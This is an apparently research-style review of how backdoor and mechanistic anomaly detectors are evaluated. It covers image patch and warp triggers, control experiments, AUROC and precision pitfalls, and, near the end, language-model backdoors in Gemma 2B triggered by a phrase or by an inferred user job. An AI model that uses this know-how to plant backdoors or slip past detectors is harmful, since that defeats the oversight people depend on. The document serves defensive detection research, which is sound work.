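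Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, does very well on CIFAR-10, where two of its three online versions beat STRIP. On the other three datasets, STRIP beats all the online versions, although the difference on GTSRB is only 0.001. These patch results alone give little reason to prefer the more complicated method. Its advantage over STRIP in the overall averages comes from other triggers.

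It is unclear how well these scores carry over to a plain white square. A patch designed to activate particular neurons may leave a different trace from one that the network learned to recognise by itself. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each of these detectors its highest DER. This requires knowing which images are triggered, which a defender would not know.

### The cost of perturbing the weights

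Functional attribution is slow because the model has to process every test image again at each step of the walk. On a single H100 GPU, it took about 120 milliseconds per image with 2,000 steps, compared with 3 milliseconds for STRIP. Keenan and colleagues found that about 250 steps were enough on a CIFAR-10 model with a blended trigger, which would lower the time to around 15 milliseconds.

These timings come from processing about 12,000 images together during one walk. A detector that scores images as they arrive must either repeat the walk or store the weights from each step. A PreAct-ResNet18 has about 11 million weights. At the usual four bytes per weight, storing 1,750 copies would take nearly 80 gigabytes, and storing 250 would take about 11.

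Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a fast activation-based detector, with a threshold low enough to catch most anomalies, and using functional attribution only on the images it flags. If the first detector flags 5% of images, the average time spent on functional attribution falls from 120 to 6 milliseconds per image. But the second detector can only remove false alarms, so it can't catch triggered images that the first one misses.

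## Checking whether the detector responds to the mechanism or to the pixels

A patch changes both the picture and how a backdoored network processes it. A detector can therefore score perfectly by picking out odd pictures, without responding to the unusual computation. In the first patch-trigger experiments, Gu and colleagues put their MNIST trigger in a corner that was dark in every clean image, so a program that only checks whether that corner is bright gets an AUROC of 1.0 without running the network.

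Photographs make this shortcut slightly less reliable. Suppose 2% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures have a white bottom-right corner. A rule that flags white corners then gets an AUROC of 0.99, because triggered pictures score higher than 98% of the clean ones and tie with the rest.

The test makes the patch easy to find, even though the detector's builder doesn't know where it is. Jenner and colleagues note that tasks vary in how much the normal untrusted inputs differ from the trusted ones. In a standard patch-trigger test, both come from the same dataset, so the patch is the only new thing in the test pictures. A detector that uses activations can still respond to the patch's pixels instead of the backdoor, because the network computes its activations from the pixels, and a bright square changes some of them whether or not the network has a backdoor.

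### Five controls

Five controls can help to separate the two explanations. The table shows what an ideal detector of each kind would do.

| Control | Detector of unusual mechanisms | Detector of unusual pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same patch to a clean model | AUROC near 0.5 | Same AUROC as on the backdoored model |
| Use near-miss patches that do not activate the backdoor | Low scores, like those of clean pictures | High scores, like those of triggered pictures |
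| Add the trigger to pictures already in the target class | High scores if the patch still influences the output | High scores |
| Add harmless stickers to the trusted set | Little change in AUROC | AUROC falls towards 0.5 as stickers become common |
| Run a pixel-only detector as a baseline | Beats the baseline on the controls above, even if both score near 1.0 on the main test | Does no better than the baseline |

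Real detectors may respond to both the pixels and the mechanism, so many results will fall between the two columns.

### The same patch on a clean model

For the first control, the experimenter trains a second network on the same images without poisoning them, fits the same detector to it, and runs the detector on the patched images from the main test. If the AUROC is near 1.0 on the backdoored network and near 0.5 on the clean one, the detector responds to something the network learned from the poisoned data. If the AUROC is near 1.0 on both, the main test provides no evidence that the detector can recognise a backdoor, although the detector might respond to the backdoor as well as the pixels.

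A trigger can noticeably affect a clean model's output, although *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) assumes the effect is negligible. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, the sticker lowered a clean network's accuracy on Swedish warning signs from 68.1% to 50.8%. The experimenter should therefore set aside pictures that the clean model labels differently once the patch is added, and report how many there were.

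The closest published experiments come from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained an 18-layer residual network to distinguish two conditions in chest X-rays. They then pasted grey squares covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image at random positions on test images, and measured the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network. The detector found larger squares more easily, and worked better in earlier layers than at the last hidden layer, where its AUROC was poor.

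This suggests that a high score in an early layer is especially weak evidence of a backdoor. A high score at the last hidden layer is stronger evidence, because an unfamiliar square may have little effect on the activations there unless the network has learned to use it. But the best layer for detection depends on the object. For X-rays with pacemakers, which the network had never seen in training, the AUROC was 0.571 at the last hidden layer and 0.751 at the best layer, which was in the deepest quarter of the network.

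Other harmless objects produce scores as high as those in many backdoor tests. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors on networks without backdoors. One task was to flag skin photographs that contained a colour chart, a card that photographers place beside the skin. With the best settings, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.97 for charts in colours similar to skin lesions and 0.95 for charts in other colours. If the charts had been backdoor triggers, these scores would have looked like successful backdoor detection.

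The patch's appearance also matters. Anthony and colleagues pasted squares covering 1% of the image onto chest X-rays, about the same share as a three-by-three patch on CIFAR-10. For networks trained on ordinary X-rays, in which the heart is bright, the AUROC was about 6% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts and trained new networks, the pattern reversed, and the AUROC was about 4% lower for the brightest squares. The reference images changed along with the networks, so the result doesn't show which change caused the reversal. Either way, the clean-model control needs to use the actual trigger rather than any square of the same size.

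One clean model is not enough, because ordinary differences in training can also affect a detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that checks the weights of language models for backdoors. The method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. This method judges models rather than inputs, but a detector that flags images containing a trigger could be just as sensitive to training settings. Testing the detector on several clean networks, trained with different settings and random seeds, would show how much its score varies without a backdoor.

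### Saliency maps can highlight a patch that the model ignores

Attribution-based detectors need the clean-model control too. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a small hospital tag to the training images of one class, so that networks learned to use the tag as a shortcut. They also trained normal networks that did not rely on it. To check the difference, they added the tag to images that a network had assigned to other classes and measured the share that switched to the tag's class, which is much like measuring an ASR. The share was above 85% for networks that relied on a shortcut and below 10% for normal ones.

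The researchers then made saliency maps of tagged images with four methods and compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their similarity measure has a maximum of 1, and they treat values above 0.75 as high. On photographs of dogs, the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for normal networks. With simple gradients, the normal networks' maps were closer to the ideal, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the networks that relied on the tag. The difference was clearer on X-rays of hands, where similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal networks.

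A bright spot on the patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch caused the label. But the maps may contain information that this comparison misses. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and found that explanations contain significant information about whether a model relies on a shortcut.

SentiNet should do better on this control than a detector that uses only the map, because it also pastes suspicious regions onto other pictures. Even if the map highlights the checkerboard, pasting the checkerboard onto other pictures should rarely change a clean network's labels.

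### Patches that do not activate the backdoor

The second control keeps the backdoored network and changes the patch. The experimenter might recolour the square, move it to another corner or remove part of it, then check that the network still gives the pictures their normal labels. The most direct measure is the detector's AUROC for separating triggered pictures from pictures with these near-miss patches. A detector that only responds to small bright squares would get about 0.5, while a detector of the backdoor mechanism should score well.

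Ordinary tests already produce some near misses, which are triggered pictures on which the backdoor fails. Experimenters often leave these out. *BaDExpert* (2023), for example, defines its task as flagging triggered inputs that get the target label and accepting clean ones. This makes sense for the main score, but comparing successful and failed triggers would be a useful extra test. The comparison is imperfect because the patch may have partly activated the backdoor in the failed cases.

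Source-specific backdoors allow a cleaner comparison. *PiDAn* (2022) describes TaCT, an attack that poisons pictures from one class but also adds the trigger to pictures from other classes. If these cover images keep their correct labels, the network learns to classify a frog with the checkerboard as an "airplane" but a ship with the checkerboard as a "ship". The experimenter can then compare triggered frogs with triggered ships, which carry identical patches. Each group should also be compared with its clean originals to remove differences between frogs and ships themselves.

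*Demon in the Variant* (2019) found that in ordinary backdoors, the trigger largely determines how the network represents a picture, regardless of what else the picture shows. Some detectors depend on this and fail on source-specific backdoors, where the trigger only works on pictures from certain classes. This failure doesn't prove that they were detecting pixels, because a source-specific mechanism may be harder to distinguish from normal processing.

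Two other kinds of attack provide near misses. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes input-aware triggers, which look like BadNets patches but differ from picture to picture. A trigger made for one picture does not work on another, so swapping triggers between pictures would give patches of the same style that don't activate the backdoor. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes triggers that combine objects, such as a hat and a bow tie. The network correctly classifies a person wearing only one of them.

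### Triggered pictures of the target class

Adding the checkerboard to a real airplane changes the picture but not the label. The network in the earlier example answers "airplane" when S = 2a + 5b − 3 is positive, where a measures wings and b measures the checkerboard. A triggered airplane with a = 3 and b = 2 has S = 13. Removing only the checkerboard lowers S to 3, and removing only the wings lowers it to 7, so the answer is still "airplane" in both cases.

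When a picture of an airplane contains the trigger and the backdoor's target label is also "airplane", the label has both a normal and an abnormal cause, so it is unclear whether the detector should flag the picture. These pictures are unsuitable for the main score, but they are a useful control because they test whether the detector relies on a mismatch between the label and the rest of the picture. If it flags triggered frogs but not triggered airplanes, it may be responding to that mismatch. If it flags both, it doesn't need the mismatch, but it could be responding to either the patch or the patch's effect on the network.

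### Harmless stickers in the trusted set

The fourth control adds images with patches to the trusted set. These patches should resemble the trigger without activating the backdoor, for example by lighting the same corner in a different pattern. A detector that responds to unusual pixels should then stop treating a bright corner as unusual.

A few stickers may not be enough. Imagine a detector that scores each picture by the squared Mahalanobis distance of one corner pixel, with brightness 0 for dark and 1 for bright. If a share p of the trusted pictures has a bright corner, the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p). The scores are then

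bright corner: (1 − p)/p

dark corner: p/(1 − p)

With stickers on 5% of the trusted pictures, a bright corner scores 19 and a dark one about 0.05, so the detector still ranks every triggered picture above every clean one. With stickers on half of them, both score 1 and the AUROC falls to 0.5. A detector that combines hundreds of directions could lose much of its accuracy with stickers on far fewer than half, because random variation in the other directions can hide a difference of 19.

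AUROC can fall even if the detector responds to more than pixels. If the network represents stickers and triggers similarly, adding stickers also increases the normal variance along the direction that reveals the backdoor. The near-miss control can help distinguish these cases.

Keenan and colleagues contaminated the trusted set of their blended-trigger network in two ways. Including images with another attack's trigger did little harm, but adding random noise to all the trusted images made one version of their method worse. The version that uses the best-matching class fell from an AUROC of 0.997 to 0.717 at the highest noise level, while the version that averages over all trusted images stayed at about 0.98. The network and the test images were the same throughout, so the first version depends on how the trusted images look. But noise can also change how a network processes an image, so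 the fall may not come from the pixels alone.

### A detector that uses only pixels

A pixel-only baseline shows how much of the task a detector can solve without the network. The obvious baseline applies the same scoring formula to the pixels, using the same trusted set. Earlier experiments with spectral signatures and activation clustering made a similar comparison, and both methods separated patched pictures from clean ones much better with activations than with raw pixels. But these methods look for large overall differences between pictures, which can hide a change in a few pixels, so their failure on pixels doesn't rule out a better pixel detector.

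Very simple pixel detectors can sometimes detect backdoor triggers. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) studies an attack that makes an image classifier output pieces of its training images. Some of the attack's triggers are artificial patterns with very low entropy, meaning their pixel values vary little. Flagging low-entropy images detected these triggers perfectly but failed on triggers that looked more like natural images.

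A detector can beat a pixel-only baseline without having found an unusual mechanism. In the colour-chart test by Anthony and colleagues, two detectors that didn't use the classifier had an AUROC of about 0.88 for charts in lesion-like colours, compared with 0.97 for the Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's activations. The classifier had no backdoor, so the higher score came from better features for recognising unusual pictures. The clean-model control is therefore a stricter test than the pixel-only baseline.

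Of the five controls, only the raw-pixel comparisons have direct results on patch triggers. For standard BadNets patches, nobody seems to have published a mechanistic anomaly detector's scores on both a backdoored network and a clean one. Nobody seems to have tested such a detector with near-miss patches or harmless stickers in the trusted set, either. Experimenters usually remove triggered pictures of the target class rather than report their scores separately.

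### How EleutherAI varied the names

Researchers found a similar problem in a text benchmark and revised the benchmark to reduce it. In the original version, language models learned to answer accurately when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained "Bob". The trusted set had only Alice prompts, so, as EleutherAI pointed out, a detector could get a perfect score just by spotting the name in the prompt.

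Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, solved this by replacing the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted prompts used only the first four Alice-like names, while the test prompts used the last twelve of each kind. Every test name was therefore new to the detector, in both normal and anomalous prompts, so an unfamiliar name no longer showed that a prompt was anomalous. The language model had learned all 32 names in training.

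With a Mahalanobis detector on one language model, the change made detection harder or no easier on every dataset except modular addition, and on many datasets the score fell a lot. Johnston and colleagues take this as support for their suspicion that the names had made the original task easier. But a model that must recognise 16 names may also learn a more complicated mechanism than one that only has to recognise "Bob", which could explain the result by making the anomaly itself harder to detect.

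The benchmark also has a version of the target-class control, because the unreliable rule sometimes gives the correct answer. EleutherAI's online Mahalanobis detector did about equally well whether the unreliable rule's answer was right or wrong, so it did not depend on the model giving a wrong answer.

A patch-trigger test could copy this design with 16 harmless patches and 16 triggers. The network would learn all 32, but the trusted set would contain only four of the harmless ones. Each test picture would carry either one of the other 12 harmless patches or a trigger. Every test picture would then have a patch that is missing from the trusted set, but only the triggers would activate the backdoor.

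### When an unusual picture is worth flagging anyway

These controls arguably matter less in practice, because an operator may want to know about an unusual input whatever the model does with it. A strange sticker on a stop sign could be an attack, and even one placed innocently can cause mistakes. In the skin-photograph experiments, purple ink lowered the accuracy of a classifier with no backdoor by 20 percentage points, and black ink lowered it by 9.

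Investigators may also be able to flag unusual inputs first and sort them afterwards. When Keenan and colleagues mapped the responses of a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, photographs of house numbers formed clusters separate from the backdoored images, so a detector that flags both could still help an investigator tell them apart.

But flagging every unusual picture can produce many false alarms. If one sign in 100 has a harmless sticker and one in 10,000 has the trigger, a perfect sticker detector raises 100 false alarms for every real attack. Unusual appearance is also a poor guide to which pictures will cause errors. Across ink colours, Anthony and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.39) between how much the ink reduced accuracy and how well the Mahalanobis distance detected it.

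The reply is also little help when an anomalous mechanism acts on an ordinary-looking input, as with the faked camera footage that still shows a diamond. And if the goal is to find unusual pictures, a pixel-only detector that performs equally well could find them without access to the network.

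## Reading a score near 1.0

A detector that passes these controls gets its score from the backdoor's mechanism. Even then, an AUROC near 1.0 can be a poor guide to how the detector compares with others and how it would perform in use.

### Equal scores for unequal detectors

In the idealised example with 512 dimensions, a trigger that shifts activations by 14.1 standard deviations gives the Mahalanobis detector an AUROC of 0.9999. Now consider a second detector that knows the trigger's direction and measures only how far an image's activations lie along it. For a shift of δ standard deviations, the two AUROCs are

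Mahalanobis: Φ(δ² / √(2048 + 4δ²))

known direction: Φ(δ / √2)

At a shift of 14.1, both detectors score 1.0 to three decimal places. At a shift of 5, the Mahalanobis detector falls to about 0.70, while the detector that is given the direction still scores 0.9998. Someone who tested them only on the stronger trigger would conclude that the two were equally good.

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, proved that knowing the direction is the best a detector can do in a simplified setting. They assume that clean data are Gaussian with covariance Σ, that the classifier is linear, and that the trigger adds a fixed vector γ to each input. For any permitted rate of false alarms, the detector that catches the most triggered inputs z uses the score

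exp(zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ))

This ranks inputs by γᵀΣ⁻¹z, their position along a single direction. A real defender doesn't know γ, so Xian and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage instead.

They compared this detector with STRIP and two others on real networks. On BadNets patches in CIFAR-10, three of the four detectors had an average AUROC of 1.0 and the fourth had 0.99. On WaNet, which subtly warps the image, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.93 and the other three about 0.4, a gap that did not show up in the patch results.

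A score near 1.0 is also weak evidence that a detector's particular design matters. In *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026) selected ten genes whose activity in blood separated patients with sepsis from healthy people with an AUROC of 1.000. But 12.5% of 2,000 randomly chosen sets of ten genes did equally well. A detector's builder could run a similar check by replacing the chosen layer or components with random ones. If the random versions also score near 1.0, the test gives no reason to prefer the builder's choice.

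### When anomalies are rare

A patch-trigger test usually has about as many triggered images as clean ones. In use, anomalies may be far rarer. Suppose that one input in 100,000 is anomalous, and that a detector catches 99% of anomalies and falsely flags 1% of normal inputs. If the scores of both groups follow Gaussians with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.9995. Out of 10 million inputs:

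- 100 are anomalous, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are normal, and the detector flags 99,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 100,098 flags are correct, about one in a thousand. On Keenan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test set, which has 4,500 triggered images and 5,000 clean ones, 98.9% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The share of flags that are correct is the precision. If a share π of inputs is anomalous, and the detector has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, then

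precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

AUROC doesn't depend on π, because it compares one anomalous input with one normal input, however many there are of each. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) recommends also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, unless either precision or the false alarm rate clearly matters more. But when nearly half of the test images are triggered, that area will look excellent too, so it is better to calculate the precision for a realistic π.

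A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the example, it narrows 10 million inputs to about 100,000 and misses only one anomaly, which may be good enough if a slower, more accurate check follows.

### Detection at very low false positive rates

For half of the flags in this example to be correct, the detector could falsely flag only about one normal input in 100,000, or 0.001%. What happens at such low rates has almost no effect on AUROC, which is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate:

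AUROC = ∫₀¹ t(f) df

False positive rates below 0.1% contribute at most 0.001 to this area. A detector that catches no anomalies until its false positive rate reaches 0.1%, and all of them from that rate up, has an AUROC of 0.999. If one input in 100,000 is anomalous, it would raise at least 100 false alarms for every anomaly it caught. Another detector might score half of the anomalies above every normal input and rank the other half at random. Its AUROC would be 0.75, but with a high threshold it could catch half of the anomalies without any false alarms.

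The idealised example shows the same problem. The table gives the share of triggered images that each detector catches at two false positive rates:

| Detector | Shift | AUROC | Caught at 0.1% | Caught at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known direction | 14.1 | 1.0000 | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.1 | 0.9999 | 99% | 89% |
| Known direction | 5 | 0.9998 | 97% | 77% |
| Mahalanobis | 10 | 0.978 | 44% | 10% |
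| Mahalanobis | 5 | 0.705 | 1% | 0.03% |

The AUROCs in the first three rows differ by only 0.0002, but at the stricter rate the share of missed images ranges from almost none to 23%. The detector with an AUROC of 0.978 misses more than half of the triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Researchers in membership inference, the task of determining whether an example was in a model's training data, have already changed how they report results. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. According to *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), the leading recent papers use false positive rates of 1% or less. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares two attacks on a CIFAR-10 model that both have an AUROC of about 0.81, but at a very low false positive rate,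 one finds 2.76% of the training examples and the other finds far fewer. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) raises the same concern about anomaly detection in general.

### What a test without errors rules out

Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold flags all 4,500 triggered images. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With n = 4,500, we can be 95% confident that the detector misses at most about 0.07% of images with this patch.

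The same rule applies to false alarms. If the detector flags none of 5,000 clean images, its false positive rate is probably below 0.06%. If one input in 100,000 is anomalous, that still allows up to 60 false alarms for every real anomaly. An error-free test of this size therefore cannot show that most flags would be correct.

The usual ways of calculating a confidence interval fail when the AUROC is exactly 1.0. Bootstrapping, for example, resamples the test data, but every resample also gives 1.0, so the interval has no width. Kolev and colleagues had this problem with 28 patients and 25 healthy people. Treating all 700 possible pairs of one patient and one healthy person as independent would have given an interval from 0.995 to 1.000, but those pairs reuse the same 53 people. The researchers instead counted only 25 pairs, the most they could form without using anyone twice, which gave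 a lower bound of 0.887.

Each triggered image in the CIFAR-10 test set is a copy of a clean one, so its 5,000 photographs yield at most 2,500 pairs of clean and triggered images that use no photograph twice. With that many pairs, a perfect AUROC would have a lower confidence bound of about 0.9988.

These bounds are tight, but they apply to one patch in one network. All 4,500 images set off the same mechanism, so they are more like repeated measurements of one anomaly than 4,500 different anomalies. To learn how well the detector works on other networks, the experimenter has to train more of them. If the detector succeeded on all of ten independently trained models, the experimenter could say with 95% confidence that it works on at least 74% of such models. Raising the 74% to 95% would take 59 models without a failure.

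Detection performance can differ greatly between models. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports much worse detection on the language model Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B, except in arithmetic, although the group trained both in the same way. The activations for normal and anomalous prompts were closer together in Llama. Testing thousands more prompts on Mistral would not have revealed this difference between the models.

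### The defence effectiveness rating

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) rewards a fall in ASR and penalises a fall in clean accuracy. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* to rate methods that repair a backdoored model. A defence that changes nothing gets 0.5, as Neural Cleanse did in one of their experiments, so a DER of 0.6 is only slightly better than doing nothing.

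A detector leaves the model unchanged, so Keenan and colleagues count a flagged clean image as an error and a flagged triggered image as a failed attack. If the detector catches a share t of the successful attacks and flags a share f of the correctly classified clean images, its rating on a model with clean accuracy ACC is

DER = (1 + t·ASR − f·ACC) / 2

The highest possible DER is (1 + ASR)/2, so a perfect detector gets 0.975 if the ASR is 95%, but only 0.75 if it is 50%. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model with an all-to-all BadNets backdoor had an ASR of 74.42%, which limits the DER to 0.872. The best defence got 0.867, which is nearly perfect for that model but would be mediocre for one with an ASR of 99%.

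This limit complicates comparisons between poisoning rates. Keenan and colleagues' best online detector averaged a DER of 0.93 at 5% poisoning and 0.63 at 0.1%. Some of that drop may come from backdoors that barely work. Wu and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.23% for BadNets at 0.1% poisoning, and at that ASR even a perfect detector would get a DER of only 0.506.

Rare false alarms also have little effect on DER. For a model with an ASR of 95% and a clean accuracy of 91%, and a detector that catches 99% of attacks, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the DER only from 0.966 to 0.970. If one input in 100,000 is anomalous, the same cut makes each flag about ten times as likely to be correct. Patches are as easy by DER as by AUROC, since Wu and colleagues found that most defences have a high DER on BadNets.

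### Choosing thresholds and layers with the labels in view

A detector's DER depends on its threshold, and Keenan and colleagues chose the best threshold for each detector. Each published DER is therefore the highest a defender could achieve with that detector on the images tested. Choosing thresholds this way treats the detectors equally, but it favours them over the repair methods in the same comparison, whose results came from BackdoorBench's leaderboard with default settings. With a free choice of threshold, a detector can always get 0.5 by flagging nothing. STRIP got exactly 0.500 against WaNet on CIFAR-10, while a repair method called ABL got as little as 0.020 on another model.

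Choosing a threshold on the test data can also overstate performance, because the threshold partly fits chance variation in that data. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this effect with data from 44,503 people. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and picked the best cutoff score in each sample. On average, this overstated the share of depressed people that the questionnaire identifies by 6.4 percentage points with samples of 100 people and 1.8 points with samples of 1,000.

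With thousands of triggered images, chance should matter less. A bigger problem is that the best threshold may differ between attacks, and the defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

The choice of layer raises the same problem. If ten layers contained no information about the trigger, the best AUROC among them would reach only about 0.51 by chance in a test with 4,500 triggered and 5,000 clean images. But real differences between layers can be much larger, as in the pacemaker experiment by Anthony and Kamnitsas. A defender would have to know in advance which layer to use to get the best layer's AUROC. Xian and colleagues avoided this problem by using the pooled output of the last convolutions in each image network against every attack. Keenan and colleagues likewise used the same random-walk settings for all image models.

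### Setting the threshold from trusted images

Setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores on held-out trusted images requires no anomaly labels. Keenan and colleagues suggest, for example, a threshold that flags 5% of trusted images. The true false positive rate could be higher because the trusted set is only a sample.

Xian and colleagues add a safety margin. Let α be the highest acceptable false positive rate, n the number of trusted images, and η the acceptable probability that the true rate exceeds α. They place the threshold so that this share of the trusted scores lies below it:

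1 − α + √(ln(2/η) / 2n)

With 1,000 trusted images and η = 5%, the margin is 0.043, so a target of 5% puts the threshold at the 99.3rd percentile of the trusted scores. The guarantee does not cover targets below 4.3%, and finding rare anomalies requires a much lower target.

A defender can get a stricter guarantee by using the highest trusted score as the threshold. By the rule of three, the false positive rate with n trusted images is then below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 images. But guaranteeing a rate of one in 100,000 this way would take about 300,000 trusted images, five times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. The defender could instead fit a curve to the highest scores and extrapolate, but might get the shape of the tail wrong.

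Both guarantees assume that the scores of trusted images and future clean images come from the same distribution, so they fail if ordinary inputs change. Kolev and colleagues trained models to separate sepsis patients from healthy people, then applied them to intensive care patients. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the models labelled 70 of 75 uninfected patients as septic. A detector that flags 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images could similarly flag a much larger share of clean pictures from a new camera.

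Trusted images also don't guarantee how many anomalies the detector will catch. As Xian and colleagues point out, such a guarantee requires an assumption about what the anomalies look like.

### What to report

Someone who publishes the result of a patch-trigger test should state:

- the patch, its position, the target class and the poisoning rate, with the measured clean accuracy and ASR of each model
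- how many models they trained independently, and the detector's score on each
- the sizes of the trusted and test sets, whether detection was online or offline, and how many images they removed because the backdoor failed
- how they chose the layer, the threshold and any other settings, and whether they used anomaly labels to do so
- the true positive rate at fixed false positive rates such as 1% and 0.1%, alongside the AUROC (with 5,000 clean images, 0.1% is only five false alarms, so much lower rates would need a larger test)
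- the number of misses and false alarms at a threshold set from trusted images alone, with an upper bound on the error rate where the count is zero
- the precision they would expect in use, and the share of anomalous inputs they assumed
- the scores of a simple baseline on the same images, and of the detector itself on a clean model shown the same patch

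## Whether success on patches predicts success on harder anomalies

A detector that does well on patches may depend on something that other anomalies lack, such as a fixed appearance or a strong effect on the activations. Researchers have tested some of the same detectors on subtler image triggers, on language models and on anomalies that nobody planted, and many of the scores were much lower.

### How STRIP works

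STRIP, the simple baseline that did so well on TrojanNN patches, exploits what makes a patch useful to an attacker. A working patch produces the target label whatever else is in the picture, so the label is unusually hard to change. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this into a test:

1. Blend the suspect image with each of N clean images, so that each blend looks like two photographs printed on top of each other.
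2. Run the blends through the model and calculate the entropy of its prediction for each one, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of label i.
3. Average the entropies and flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. It is 1 bit if the model gives two labels a probability of 50% each, and 0.08 bits if it gives one label 99% and the other 1%.

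Gao and colleagues illustrated this with an MNIST network that labelled any digit as 7 if it had a square in the bottom right corner. They blended each of several digits with 1,000 others. The network gave varying labels to the blends of a clean digit but always answered 7 when the digit had the square. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall, and in most of the tests it made no errors of either kind.

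STRIP needs only the model's outputs, so it provides no direct evidence about internal mechanisms. It also needs a trigger that survives blending.

### From a patch to a warp

The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a slight warp, the same for every triggered image, that adds nothing to the picture. To make it, Nguyen and Tran choose small random shifts for a four-by-four grid of points, interpolate them smoothly across the image, and move the pixels accordingly. During training they also include images with other warps and correct labels, so that the network has to learn this particular warp. On CIFAR-10 the attack success rate was 99.55%.

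People find the warp hard to see. When 40 trained participants tried to pick out altered traffic signs, they mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of the signs with patches.

STRIP fails because blending breaks the warp, which makes the model's predictions for a warped image as uncertain as for a clean one. Spectral signatures and Grad-CAM, which both work on patches, failed too. Nguyen and Tran compared 5,000 clean images with 1,172 warped ones along the direction that spectral signatures uses, and the two groups overlapped completely. The backdoored model's Grad-CAM maps looked like those of a clean model. Nguyen and Tran suggest that older backdoors rely on a few dominant neurons and that theirs does not.

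Keenan and colleagues ran STRIP and functional attribution, which compares how losses respond to small weight changes, on the same backdoored models. These are the defence effectiveness ratings on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, where 0.5 means no better than no defence:

| Detector | TrojanNN patch | Blended image | WaNet warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.975 | 0.791 | 0.500 |
| Functional attribution, average correlation | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.873 |
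| Functional attribution, best class, concordance | 0.984 | 0.946 | 0.908 |
| Functional attribution, best class, Pearson | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.913 |

STRIP scores higher than one of the three versions of functional attribution on the patch, but lower than all three versions on the other triggers. The reversal is larger when scores are averaged across all four datasets. STRIP then scores 0.99 on the patch, 0.78 on the blended image and 0.58 on the warp, while the average-correlation version of functional attribution scores between 0.90 and 0.91 on each trigger. Someone who chose between these two detectors by their patch scores would pick STRIP, which is much worse at detecting the warp.

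Functional attribution's drop on the warp may be partly due to the backdoor itself, because a lower attack success rate reduces the highest possible rating. This can't explain STRIP's drop, because functional attribution got 0.913 on the same model, so there were plenty of successful attacks to detect.

Functional attribution also has weaknesses. On Tiny ImageNet, two of its three online versions scored 0.500 against BPP, a barely visible trigger, and the third scored 0.765. The offline version scored 0.998.

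### A trigger that the model has to infer

Keenan and colleagues also planted two backdoors in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The first made the model reply with a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a fixed phrase. For the second, every prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply if the biography described a software engineer. The model had to infer the user's job from the text.

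Both backdoors worked on at least 97% of triggered prompts, and the researchers left out the failures. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | Fixed phrase | Biography |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations rescaled to equal length | 0.953 | 0.581 |
| Autoencoder, which flags activations it reconstructs badly | 0.956 | 0.454 |
| TED, which follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer | 0.972 | 0.761 |
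| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 |

The four activation-based detectors score within 0.03 of one another on the fixed phrase, but they range from worse than chance to moderately good on the biographies. The autoencoder falls from second best to worst.

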